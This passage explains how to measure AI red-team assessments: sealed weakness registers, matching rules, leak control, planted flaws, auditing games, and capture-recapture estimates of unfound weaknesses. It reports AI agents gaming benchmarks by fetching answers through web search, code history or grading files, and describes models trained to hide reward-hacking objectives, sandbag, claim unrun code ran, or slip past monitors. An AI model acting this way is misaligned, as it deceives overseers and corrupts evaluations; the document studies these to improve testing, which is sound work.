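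According to *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*, by the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, ten places where an attacker can slip commands to the database don't count as one weakness just because they are of the same type, since each usually needs its own repair. If an application has no protection against forged requests, 50 vulnerable pages may be a single weakness, because switching the protection on can repair them all. But if 45 of the pages have the protection and five lack it, those five are separate weaknesses. Bugcrowd also doesn't count a filter in front of the application as a fix, because attackers get around filters and the underlying fault remains. The same reasoning applies well to AI. If the company blocked both upload prompts with a filter that also stopped 50 unrelated prompts, that wouldn't make all 52 the same weakness.

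The test of separate fixes works for the upload tool because the tool is ordinary code, but it works badly for faults in the model itself. Someone could argue that all prompt injections have the same root cause, that the model doesn't reliably separate its instructions from the text it reads. All the prompt-injection entries in the register would then become one entry, and a team that found any prompt injection would have rediscovered it. If each wording were instead treated as a separate weakness, almost none of the team's findings would match an entry.

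A workable compromise is to treat two model failures as the same weakness if the malicious text arrives by the same channel (a package comment, an email, a web page), the agent takes the same forbidden action, and the same safeguard fails to stop it. Other companies could sensibly pick a different convention. It matters more that the plan sets the rule in advance, with several example pairs, and that nobody changes it after seeing the findings. The CVE Program similarly doesn't apply rule changes to numbers it has already assigned.

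The matching rule also has to cover attacks that only get past a filter. The CVE Program advises against treating a bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. An AI company that followed this advice would leave many successful attacks on its safeguards off the register, and for some AI products those are the weaknesses people worry about most.

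A finding matches a listed weakness only if it identifies the same vulnerability, not just the same part of the system. Shi and colleagues found that AI agents often fix a different vulnerability from the intended one, sometimes in the same region of the code. Claude Opus 4.5's patches passed the project's tests in 19.2% of tasks but stopped the intended crash in only 7.6%. A matcher who looked only at the location would have credited the agent with vulnerabilities it never found.

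### From the search to the unsealing

The outside team searches for two weeks, then lodges 21 reports with the third party, dated and hashed like the register. It can't add to them afterwards. Someone checks whether the reports are valid before anyone compares them with the register, so the company can't reject a finding because it is new and embarrassing. Four reports repeat others, and another person can't reproduce the findings in two more, which leaves 15 valid, distinct findings.

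The testers must tell the control team about a dangerous finding the day they discover it. The register is already frozen, so the company can't then add the finding to its list of known weaknesses.

Neither the company nor the testers should decide which findings match entries on the list. The company may want many matches, since each one turns a discovery into something it already knew, and the testers usually prefer new findings, which make them look skilled. The control team gives the job to people outside both teams who understand the system. The control team first rewrites entries and findings in one format, removes names, dates and status, and randomizes the order within each pair. The matchers then decide whether the two descriptions are of the same weakness under the rule. They don't know which description came from the company, so they can't tell whom a yes would help. There are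 360 possible pairs (15 × 24), but most are obviously different.

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, uses a comparable procedure to check the answers in a benchmark of safe and vulnerable code, according to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*. Several reviewers check each answer without seeing one another's decisions, disagreements go to further review, and people settle what is left. AWS moves any sample still in dispute to an unscored set rather than relabeling it. Losing a few samples matters little to AWS, which has 9,695 scored ones, but a company with only 15 findings should keep the disputed ones in its published results and mark them as disputed.

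Some pairs will match only in part. A finding may cover half of an entry, or involve the same missing check but cause much worse damage, or be one step in an attack that the register describes as a whole. The matching rule can deal with most of this in advance:

- An entry counts as rediscovered at most once, however many findings match it.
- If one finding truly covers two entries, both count, and the company should ask why it hadn't merged them.
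- If the root cause is the same but the consequence is worse, the finding is a rediscovery, and the company corrects the severity of the entry.
- If a finding covers only part of an entry, the matchers record a partial match, and the company publishes the rate with and without it.

In the example, nine of the 15 findings fully match nine different sealed entries, and the other six match none and count as new. If two of the nine had been partial matches, the company would have reported from 7 of 24 (29%) to 9 of 24 (38%).

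The control team unseals the register only after that. The testers check the hash, read the 24 entries and see how the matchers paired them with the findings. They can object to a decision, and the final report should include the objection, but they can't reword a finding to make it match an entry.

### Leaks

A tester can learn about a sealed entry without ever seeing the register. The usual routes are these:

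| Source of the leak | What the control team can do |
|---|---|
| Code comments ("this skips the permission check for now") | Remove them from the testers' copy |
| The history of changes to the code | Supply a copy without the history |
| Tickets and internal chat | Give no access until the unsealing |
| Interviews with staff | Postpone them, or have someone from the control team sit in |
| Earlier public reports | Mark the entry as public and report public entries separately |
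| An AI tester's web access | Cut the test environment off from outside networks |
| An AI tester's training data | Compare the date of the model's training data with the date each weakness became public |

Real attackers can read public reports too, so a company that wants to know what they could do to it may prefer to leave web access on and accept that the rate will then count weaknesses found by reading reports as well as those found by searching. Stripping comments from the code also makes the test less realistic, since anyone who stole the code would get the comments with it.

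AI agents are particularly good at finding answers that people leave accessible. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, Northwestern University, 2026) describes three cases from tests in which Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to repair a known bug without seeing the developers' own repair (the "upstream fix").

In one case, Le and colleagues left web search on, which is the default. The agent's first four actions after reading the bug description were web lookups, and the fourth fetched the upstream fix. The agent later submitted a repair that followed the same approach and cited the page. An agent that can run commands can also use them to download pages, so switching off the search tool would not have been enough to prevent this.

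In another case, Le and colleagues deliberately left the project's full history in the agent's copy. According to the bug description, an old fault had returned, so the agent looked up the earlier repair and copied it almost line for line. The researchers point out that this wasn't malicious and that a human developer would have done the same. Their normal setup replaces the history with a new one containing only the faulty version.

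The remaining case involved an early version of the test setup, in which the agent had full permissions on its machine and could read a folder that also held the grading material. When Le and colleagues recreated this setup, a configuration file in the folder led to the upstream fix, and the agent's edits were textually identical to that fix. The remedy is to store the grading material separately from the agent's files and give the agent access only to its own. A company makes the same mistake if it stores its sealed register on the same server as the test environment.

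Two of the three cases were reconstructions, so they show how the leaks work better than how common they are. Le and colleagues report that individual faults of this general kind affected between about 5% and 32% of cases in a full run. The 5% is for the wrong permissions, and the 32% is for a scoring fault that leaked nothing but made correct repairs look like failures. The team also reviewed 13 existing benchmarks and datasets. Each of the five built for AI agents left at least one of nine pitfalls unaddressed, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*.

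Training data is harder to deal with, because nobody can remove what a finished model has memorised. The benchmark *PatchBench* (2026) avoids this problem by moving old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same software and altering the code, so that a memorised repair no longer works. A company can do the same with planted flaws, but not with its product's real weaknesses. For those, it can ask a fresh copy of the testing model, with no access to the product, to list the product's known weaknesses, and then mark any entry that the model lists. The model may still have memorised weaknesses that it doesn't list.

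Since some leaks will happen anyway, the control team keeps a contamination log, much as a TIBER-EU team records its leg-ups. The log lists the time of each leak, the tester, the entry, how the tester learned of it, and which findings the tester had already submitted. Leaks to AI testers are easier to detect because their commands leave a record that someone can search for forbidden files and web pages. Le and colleagues caught their agents by reading such records. The control team depends on human testers to report leaks themselves, so the rules shouldn't punish them for doing so.

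If the team reported a weakness before its entry leaked, the rediscovery still counts. Otherwise, nobody can know whether the team would have found it in the remaining days. Dropping such entries from the total raises the rate, because it removes only weaknesses the team had not yet found. It is better to give two rates, one counting these entries as missed and the other counting them as found. In the example, nine clean rediscoveries and one such entry would give rates of 9 of 24 (38%) and 10 of 24 (42%). A hint about one entry may also help testers find related ones. If the log shows that testers have learned about a large part of the register, the control team should end the blind segment early and report that it did.

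### Fixes made during the test

If the company fixes a sealed weakness on day four of a 14-day blind segment, the testers have only four days to find it, and a sudden change in the agent's behaviour may show them where to look. *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI’s agents could slip past its monitor* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff already knew of one problem that METR and Redwood Research reported from their 2026 pilot review there, and fixed it during the exercise.

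Leaving customers exposed for two weeks to protect a measurement would be hard to defend. The company can usually give the testers a frozen copy and repair the version customers use. If the agent depends on an outside provider's model, or on services the company can't copy, the control team records the date of each change, and the company reports the rate both ways, as it does for a leaked entry.

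### Gaming the count

The crudest way for the company to cheat is to add a weakness to the list after the testers report it, then claim to have known about it already. The company can't do this if it handed over the list's hash before the testers began.

It is easier to pad the list. A company that wants to reassure customers by making its testers look thorough could add 16 trivial faults that anyone would notice. In the example, this would raise the rate from 9 of 24 to 25 of 40, or 63%, although the testers had found nothing more of importance. A company that wants its weaknesses to look hard to find could add obscure ones to lower the rate. The remedy for both is to have the third party review the entries before the freeze, and to publish the rate for each level of severity as well as overall. A company can also pad the list by splitting one weakness into several entries, and testers can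 pad their findings by reporting one fault repeatedly in different words. Merging entries and reports under the matching rule corrects both.

Vague entries do more damage. "The agent sometimes follows malicious instructions" would match most of the team's 15 findings, and could make all six new ones count as known. The third party should reject any entry that lacks a reproducible example or that could match two clearly different faults. The company can list such general concerns on a separate page and leave them out of the count.

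Bug bounties show what happens when outsiders can't check a claim of prior knowledge. Google tells researchers that it may close a report because its own staff found the issue first. Anderson likewise allows an owner to mark a report as a duplicate of something it knew internally, but asks the owner to be fair and explain the decision, and recommends giving the people who sort the reports a list of known vulnerabilities beforehand. The owner's claim may well be true, but the researcher loses money by it and usually has to trust the company. TechTarget reports complaints from researchers about HackerOne, including that its mediation process rarely favours them.

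OpenAI faced a version of this problem in August 2025, when it offered $500,000 in prizes for new vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. A third party's copy of the rules for OpenAI's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025) includes a novelty scale from 0 to 10, on which a "straight duplicate" of a known vulnerability scores 0, a simple variation 1 and a substantially new pathway 5. Infosecurity Magazine also lists novelty among the judging criteria. The contest had a way of locking findings, since entrants kept them private until the deadline and edit times helped decide who came first.

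OpenAI's red-teaming contest doesn't seem to have had a sealed list to compare findings with. Weedon (2025) objected in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that it was unclear what the existing body of known vulnerabilities included, or whether anyone had addressed them. Under the rules, entrants were to find problems that nobody had "previously reported", which could mean reported publicly, reported to OpenAI, or found in OpenAI's own tests. Entrants could search the public record but had no way to check the other two. If OpenAI had published a hash of its internal list on the day the contest opened, and the list itself after the judging, entrants could have checked whether a finding that scored 0 had been on it.

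## What does the share of known weaknesses found again show?

The outside team found 9 of the coding agent's 24 sealed entries, a rediscovery rate of 37.5%. This is easy to confuse with the share of the team's own findings that the company already knew about, which is 9 of 15, or 60%.

The rate is the share of the company's known weaknesses that this team found again, with this access, in 240 working hours. The company needs other information to judge whether 37.5% is a good result, and still more to infer anything from it about weaknesses that nobody has found.

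### How precise is a rate from 24 entries?

As a description of this register, 9 of 24 is exact. It becomes uncertain when the company uses it to judge the team's skill or to predict how the team would do on similar weaknesses, because luck affects what a team finds in two weeks. A 95% interval expresses that uncertainty, and Wilson's formula for it works well with small counts:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

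Here p is the observed rate (0.375), n is the number of entries (24), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.39 ± 0.18, or about 21% to 57%.

This range is too wide to separate a good team from an average one. Suppose that all entries are equally hard to find and that finding one doesn't help with another. A team that finds half the entries on average would find nine or fewer of the 24 about 15% of the time. A team that finds only a quarter on average would find nine or more about 12% of the time. If the company hired one team that finds 50% on average and another that finds 35%, the weaker team would find at least as many entries as the stronger nearly one time in five.

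The company would need about 90 entries to narrow the interval to ten percentage points on either side. It shouldn't split entries to reach that number, since splitting adds to the count without adding information.

Even the wide interval is probably too narrow, because real entries are related. If eight of the 24 are prompt injections through different channels, a tester may find most of them or none, depending on their skill at prompt injection. The 24 entries then provide less information than 24 unrelated ones would.

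### Severity, component and hours

An overall rate can hide poor results on the most serious weaknesses. Suppose the team found two of the register's eight high-severity entries, four of its ten medium and three of its six low. The overall rate would be 38%, but the team would have missed three quarters of the high-severity weaknesses. Rates for each severity level are even less precise than the overall rate because the groups are smaller. The interval for 2 of 8, for example, runs from 7% to 59%. The company should therefore publish the counts as well as the percentages.

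Counts by component are most useful next to the hours that the team spent on each:

| Component | Sealed entries | Rediscovered | Tester hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package reader | 10 | 6 | 130 |
| File tools | 8 | 3 | 90 |
| Payment system | 6 | 0 | 20 |

The team barely tested the payment system, spending only 20 hours on it. On the package reader, it made one rediscovery for every 22 hours. At that pace, 20 hours would yield about one, so finding none on the payment system isn't surprising. Without the last column, the payment system would look either very secure or beyond the team's abilities.

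The company should also record when each rediscovery happened. If eight of the nine came in the first week, another week would probably add few. If the team was still finding one every day when the assessment ended, the share found mostly reflects how much time the team had.

### What can make the rate low or high?

Several explanations fit the same rate, but they predict different things about what the company would see if it looked further.

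| Rate | Possible reason | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak testers | They also miss planted flaws that other teams find |
| Low | Too little time | They were still rediscovering entries at the end |
| Low | Poor access | A similar team with more access finds the missing entries |
| Low | Entries that are hard to find | Other capable teams miss them too |
| Low | Entries that aren't real | Nobody can reproduce them in the validation segment |
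| High | Able testers | They also find difficult planted flaws and new weaknesses |
| High | Easy entries | A cheap automated search finds most of them |
| High | Leaks | The rate falls when fresh testers work without the leaked material |

The company can check some of this without hiring anyone else. If it found an entry only because a customer reported a strange incident after a year of use, missing that entry doesn't show that a team without the report is weak. If the company learns in the validation segment that three of the 15 missed entries don't work in the tested version, the corrected rate is 9 of 21, or 43%.

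When a tester finds a high share of the known weaknesses again, it is hard to tell whether skill or a leak explains it, because more able testers are also better at noticing leaks. *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark that uses games to test how well AI agents reason about causes, had a flaw that let agents see the hidden name of the scenario they were playing. Agents repeated the name in their final reports in 20% to 62% of trials, depending on the model, and stronger models generally did so more often. The researchers then compared the agents' results with and without the name. A company can run the same comparison for a leak in its own assessment, using fresh copies of an AI tester.

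### The register is a biased sample of weaknesses

The team found 38% of the weaknesses the company knows about, but it may have found a different share of those the company doesn't know about. The two shares would probably be similar if the register were a random sample of all the agent's weaknesses, but two processes make it unrepresentative.

Repair is one source of bias in a register of open issues, which holds what the company has found and not yet fixed. Someone can add a missing permission check in an afternoon, so that entry soon leaves the register, while a prompt injection that nobody knows how to stop remains for years. The open entries therefore overrepresent weaknesses that are hard to fix, including some that testers know well.

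The other is discovery, because a weakness that the company's methods can't detect never enters the register. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model. The paper's test prompts gave no sign that the model would claim to have run code it hadn't run, but another group's large automated search had found prompts that make it do so. An owner who relied on the test prompts would have had no register entry for this behaviour.

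Suppose the coding agent has 56 weaknesses that the company doesn't know about. Sixteen resemble the entries in the register, and the team finds six of them, the same 37.5% as in the register. The other 40 need kinds of attack that neither the company nor the team tries, so the team finds none of them. It has then found only 11% of the unknown weaknesses. Under different assumptions, that share could be higher than the register's rate. The overlap between the two lists can support an estimate of the total number of undiscovered weaknesses only under assumptions about whether the weaknesses the company missed are also harder for the team to find.

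### A missed entry isn't safe from attackers

The company also should not conclude that attackers are unlikely to find the 15 entries the team missed. The team had two weeks, but attackers can take months, and there may be many of them. A team with a 20% chance of finding a particular weakness in two weeks will usually miss it, but if ten such teams search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Attackers who share the same habits aren't fully independent, which lowers that figure, but some attackers will use methods the hired team never tried.

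One team's failure to find a known weakness is only weak evidence that outsiders can't find it, so the company shouldn't lower the priority of fixing a dangerous weakness because one team missed it.

### Planted flaws

The company can avoid part of the selection problem by planting flaws in the copy of the agent that the testers attack. It can choose how many to plant, how severe they are and which components contain them, and confirm beforehand that each one works. The company doesn't have to discover these flaws, so it can include kinds that its own tests would miss, if somebody thinks of them. It should ask outsiders to design some, since its own staff will tend to plant what they already know.

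The company can also reintroduce real weaknesses that it has repaired. These are more realistic than invented ones, and they bring back into the test the easily fixed weaknesses that have left the register. But they can't represent weaknesses that the company was never able to find. The company needs to calculate the discovery rate for planted flaws separately from the rediscovery rate, and it must never let planted flaws reach customers.

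The main drawback of planted flaws is that they may be unrealistic. A person who plants a flaw on purpose may make it too obvious, put it somewhere a real mistake would never occur, or leave traces of having planted it. A team could then do well on planted flaws and badly on real ones, or the reverse.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest contest of this kind for automated systems took place in August 2025, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the contest's records. Several of the paper's authors had competed in the contest or helped to organise it.

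Seven teams each entered an automated system, which worked without human help for about 143 hours. The systems examined 48 scored projects, based on 24 open-source programs that contained 63 known flaws. The organisers had written most of these flaws by hand, modelling them on past faults, so that language models couldn't find them by recall alone. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems had the source code and, for 32 projects, the recent change to examine. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, the systems had no internet access except to approved language models and the resources needed to build them. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it.

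Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA. Dividing 54 by the 63 flaws in the scored projects gives 86%, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77% because it counts 70 known vulnerabilities. The 54 flaws are the combined finds of seven teams, so a company that hires only one team should expect it to find fewer.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten programs. DARPA (2024) reported that at the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 planted flaws and one real one. The real flaws show that the systems could do more than recognise flaws the organisers had made. But nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contain, so the share found can't be calculated and compared with the share of planted flaws found.

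Some of the planted flaws were plainly artificial. Zhang and colleagues mention backdoors marked with a "flag" string, as in hacking games, which a system could repair just by deleting them. The code changes with planted flaws were also short, at 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without ran from 3,200 lines to over a million.

### Why low scores were hard to explain

The researchers could not say which systems were the most capable, even with the contest's database and the teams' own code. A low score might result from a lack of ability, a breakdown or a choice of strategy, and they write that "we cannot tell them apart". They consider a high score somewhat more informative, because a system can't find flaws without some effective method.

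Many failures had little to do with skill. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed two of the systems. Another system broke down early, and its only output was more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tested their input only once discarded a correct finding. A human team can lose findings in the same way if it tests an unreliable attack on the coding agent too few times.

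Zhang and colleagues instead measured how hard the flaws were to find. They ran plain fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it fail, for up to six hours on each relevant part of the software. Over three runs, this found 34 of the 63 flaws without any language model. When a system missed one of those 34, the cause was more likely a technical breakdown than a lack of ability.

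The method found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. An overall rate would therefore have depended heavily on how many C and Java flaws the organisers included. A company can check its own register in a similar way by running a cheap automated search for all 24 entries and seeing which it finds.

The contest results also fit the idea that systems find more flaws when they know where to look. Of the 22 flaws that the systems found and fuzzing missed, 15 were in projects where the systems knew which code change to examine, although fewer than half of all the planted flaws were in such projects. But the flaws in the two groups of projects may have differed in other ways.

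The evidence about effort is less clear. Teams that spent more on language models generally scored higher, but a crashed system stops both spending and scoring. No team used its whole budget, so the lower scores weren't simply due to a lack of money. The flaw planted in the video software dav1d also shows that a miss proves little, since only one of the seven systems handled it correctly.

### Blind searches for planted behaviours in models

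In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another tries to discover it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward-hacking objective (pursuing high scores in training instead of what the scores were supposed to measure) and trained it to conceal this. Four human teams with different access then investigated the model. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 30% to 95%.

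Fresh copies of an AI agent can repeat this game, which a human team can play only once. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents run in parallel raised this to 42%. The agents often fixated on an early idea, and pooling their findings reduced that problem. Tools for examining the model's internals and a way to search its training data were key to winning. Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, so they may do worse elsewhere.

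Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A team of three or four testers received five models and had to decide which were sandbagging (performing worse on tests than they could). Two were, and the other three had harmless oddities meant to cause false alarms. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internals. It classified one of the five correctly, catching one sandbagging model, missing the other and wrongly flagging all three harmless models.

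A rate that counted only the hits would be 1 of 2, or 50%, which would look respectable even though the team did worse than guessing. For the same reason, a company should publish the number of invalid reports next to its rediscovery rate.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It identified the sandbagging model it had missed, because training on a single correct example was enough to restore that model's performance. But it still classified only two of the five models correctly, since training can also improve honest models. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and so few models can't support statistical guarantees.

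### What AuditBench shows about access and effort

AuditBench has many more cases, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, into versions of an openly available model. They planted each behaviour in two ways and combined each of these with two ways of teaching the model not to confess.

An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, and stopped after writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words). A run succeeded if any of up to ten guesses described the planted behaviour.

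| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus another AI system that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus records of another auditing agent's test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that adjusts the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

More access didn't reliably help. The honesty tool often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. When the investigator had the other agent's records, it relied on them and explored less. This partly supports the worry that information can steer a search, though human testers may be less easily distracted. The best tool needed no access to the model's internals. It automatically produced many varied inputs, which the investigator rarely managed on its own.

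How hard a behaviour was to find also depended on the method. With ordinary chat, the investigator detected a bias about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 17. With the other agent's records, the figures were 37 and 41. A company that calls an entry "hard to find" should therefore state which method the testers used.

The 16 repetitions make the results for these 14 behaviours quite precise, but they don't give the same precision about other behaviours, because the sample still contains only 14. A company that runs 100 copies of an AI tester against 24 entries has the same limitation.

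Kane and colleagues found further evidence that auditors who are allowed to train a model can find behaviours they would miss by talking to it. They tried ten prompting tricks on five models with hidden behaviours and five matching models without them, and couldn't tell the two groups apart. They then trained a small part of each model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour. The models that already had the behaviour learned it more readily. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model. However, the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour in advance, and they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

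### How the planting affects the result

AuditBench success rates also varied with how the researchers had planted the hidden behaviour. The easiest and hardest groups of models covered the same 14 behaviours. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

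Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism* that planting a weakness can also damage a model in ways that affect the search. They examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow secret rules, for instance about whether to buy a car. The training had made many of them worse at ordinary conversation and made their written reasoning look unnatural. After Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained the models with a gentler method, one technique for reading a model's internals recovered the secret rule better, especially in the models whose general abilities had improved most.

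They suggest checking that a planted behaviour appears when it should, that the model keeps its other abilities, and that its outputs and internals otherwise look normal. A company could apply the same checks to planted flaws in its coding agent. These checks are useful because planting sometimes fails. Before their own test, Kane and colleagues had to select the AuditBench models that clearly showed their planted behaviour.

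Even good checks don't prove that planted behaviours resemble natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours also helps them find behaviours that arise naturally. Anthropic acknowledges similar doubts about its own experiments, as do Sheshadri and colleagues about theirs.

### Why a planted objective differs from a security hole

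A hidden objective may influence many of a model's answers, so an auditor can collect small clues from ordinary conversations. A security hole may give no sign until somebody sends exactly the right input. For example, a missing permission check in the coding agent's upload tool has no effect on sessions in which nobody tries to misuse it.

The tests for success also differ. An AuditBench investigator succeeds by describing the behaviour, even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. A security tester has to demonstrate an attack, and most clients would doubt a report if the tester's other nine were wrong. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a computer could check each claimed flaw by running the input, but somebody has to judge whether a description of an objective is close enough.

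The auditors in these games also know more about what they are looking for than product testers do. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which used the AuditBench investigator in its own tests, reports that the investigator is told the model may contain a planted behaviour. In those tests, it was also told to look for a biased preference. A product tester doesn't know how many weaknesses there are or what kind to expect, and finding one doesn't complete the search. The auditor's task is harder in one respect, because the researchers train the model to hide its objective, while ordinary code doesn't resist inspection.

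The coding agent has two kinds of weakness. Deleting files without permission is a tendency of the model, and testers could find it by watching many ordinary sessions, much as an auditor finds a planted behaviour. The missing check in the upload tool is a conventional security hole. A team may be good at finding one kind and poor at finding the other, so the company should plant flaws of both kinds and report the results separately.

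## Can the overlap estimate how many weaknesses nobody has found?

Together, the company and the outside team know of 30 weaknesses in the coding agent (the 24 sealed entries and the team's six new findings). The nine weaknesses on both lists allow a rough estimate of how many more there are, using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals.

To estimate how many turtles live in a lake, a biologist catches 24, marks them and releases them. A week later she catches 15, nine of them marked. In a staged-disclosure assessment, the register is the first catch, the team's valid findings are the second, and the rediscoveries are the marked turtles in the second catch.

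Call the number of sealed entries n₁, the number of findings n₂, the number of rediscoveries m and the unknown total N. The team found m/n₁ of the register and n₂/N of all the weaknesses. If it found the same share of both, then

n₂/N = m/n₁, so N = n₁n₂/m = 24 × 15 ÷ 9 = 40

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. With 30 weaknesses already known, it leaves ten that nobody has found.

### How uncertain is the estimate?

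With small counts the formula tends to run high, because a chance shortage of matches raises the result more than a chance surplus lowers it. If there are no matches, it gives no answer at all. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = 25 × 16 ÷ 10 − 1 = 39

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by luck, is

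√[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) ÷ ((m + 1)²(m + 2))] = √(36,000 ÷ 1,100) ≈ 5.7

The range within about two standard errors of the estimate is 28 to 50. The total can't be below the 30 already known, so the range becomes 30 to 50. The estimated number of unfound weaknesses is about nine, but it could be anywhere from zero to 20.

Even that is too optimistic, because the error is lopsided with so few matches. Mauricio Sadinle's 2009 interval for small samples puts the total at about 32 to 67, which leaves between 2 and 37 weaknesses unfound. More data improves the estimate only slowly. If every count were four times as large, the estimate of unfound weaknesses would be about 39, with a range of roughly 14 to 64.

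These ranges account only for chance. They assume that the set of weaknesses stays the same, the matching is correct, the two searches are independent, and every weakness is equally easy to find.

### Do the assumptions hold for a real register?

The first assumption is the easiest to satisfy, because the company can freeze a copy of the agent and count only the weaknesses in that copy. If three entries in the register don't work in that copy, the register shrinks to 21 and Chapman's estimate falls from 39 to 34. Earlier repairs don't bias the estimate as long as the repaired weaknesses were about as easy for outsiders to find as those that remain.

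Matching errors can distort the estimate much more. In the example, two of the nine rediscoveries might be only partial matches. If the matchers reject both, the team has seven rediscoveries and eight new findings, and the estimate rises from 39 to 49. The number of unfound weaknesses then nearly doubles, from nine to 17, even though the findings themselves have not changed. Invalid findings also raise the estimate of unfound weaknesses, because they rarely match a register entry and so count as new.

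Sealing the register removes only the most direct kind of dependence between the searches. The company's staff and the testers may still have read the same articles, used the same AI tools, or worked from similar instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that the risk area named in the instructions changed what testers elicited about as much as the choice of target model did. Two teams with the same brief may therefore overlap more than two teams with different briefs, even if they never communicate.

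It is unrealistic to assume that every weakness is equally likely to be found. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes tests in which researchers gave AI models the code containing two vulnerabilities that Anthropic had publicised. In one test, all eight models caught the vulnerability in the operating system FreeBSD, but results on the one in OpenBSD varied widely. In a separate test of the OpenBSD vulnerability, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced it in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. The models had an advantage because they were given the relevant code, but the difference between the two vulnerabilities is still large.

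Fortunately, the formula doesn't need every weakness to be equally easy. Suppose the company finds weakness i with probability aᵢ and the team finds it with probability bᵢ. If the two searches are otherwise independent, the estimate comes out at about

N × (average of a × average of b) ÷ (average of ab)

If the weaknesses that are easy for the company to find are no easier than average for the team, the fraction equals 1 and the estimate is right. The estimate is wrong when the same weaknesses are easy for both to find.

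### Two ways to get a badly wrong answer

Suppose an agent has 100 weaknesses. Thirty are easy, and each party finds each of them with probability 0.6. The other 70 are hard, with a probability of 0.1. On average each party finds 25 weaknesses (18 easy and seven hard), and 11.5 of them are on both lists:

30 × 0.6² + 70 × 0.1² = 10.8 + 0.7 = 11.5

The estimate is 25 × 25 ÷ 11.5, or about 54 weaknesses. The parties together know of 38.5, so the company would think about 16 remain when more than 60 actually do. The overlap is large because both parties keep finding the easy weaknesses, so it is very little help in estimating how many others exist.

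In the extreme case, neither party could find some weaknesses at all. If 40 of the coding agent's 80 weaknesses need kinds of attack that neither party tries, as supposed earlier, the counts don't change and the estimate is still 40.

Steering the testers away from areas the company already knows well produces the opposite error. Suppose the 100 weaknesses are split evenly between a tool the company has examined carefully and the rest of the product. The company finds 60% of those in the tool and 10% of the others. It then asks the outside team to concentrate on the rest of the product, so the team finds 10% in the tool and 60% elsewhere. Each party finds 35 weaknesses, but only six are on both lists, so the estimate is 35 × 35 ÷ 6, or about 204. Together they have found 64, so the company would think about 140 weaknesses remain, when the true number is 36.

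Estimating each area separately would avoid this error, because the formula gives the correct answer of 50 within each one. But real counts soon become too small to split. The team found none of the six payment-system entries. If none of its new findings was there either, Chapman's formula gives 7 × 1 ÷ 1 − 1 = 6, which would mean the company already knew about every weakness in a component the team had hardly tested.

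Both errors can occur in the same assessment. If the parties' shared habits increase the overlap while the scope reduces it, the company can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

### What happened in software inspection

Software engineers have tried the method since the early 1990s. In a software inspection, several people separately read a design document or code and list its faults. In *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992), Eick, Loader and colleagues applied capture-recapture to such lists at AT&T Bell Laboratories. If the estimate suggested that many faults remained, the team could inspect the document again before anyone built on it. Nobody knew the true number of faults in those documents, so the work was better evidence that the method was usable than that it was accurate.

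*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared estimates with the actual number of defects. With too few inspectors, none of the models was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low, as the example with 30 easy weaknesses suggests.

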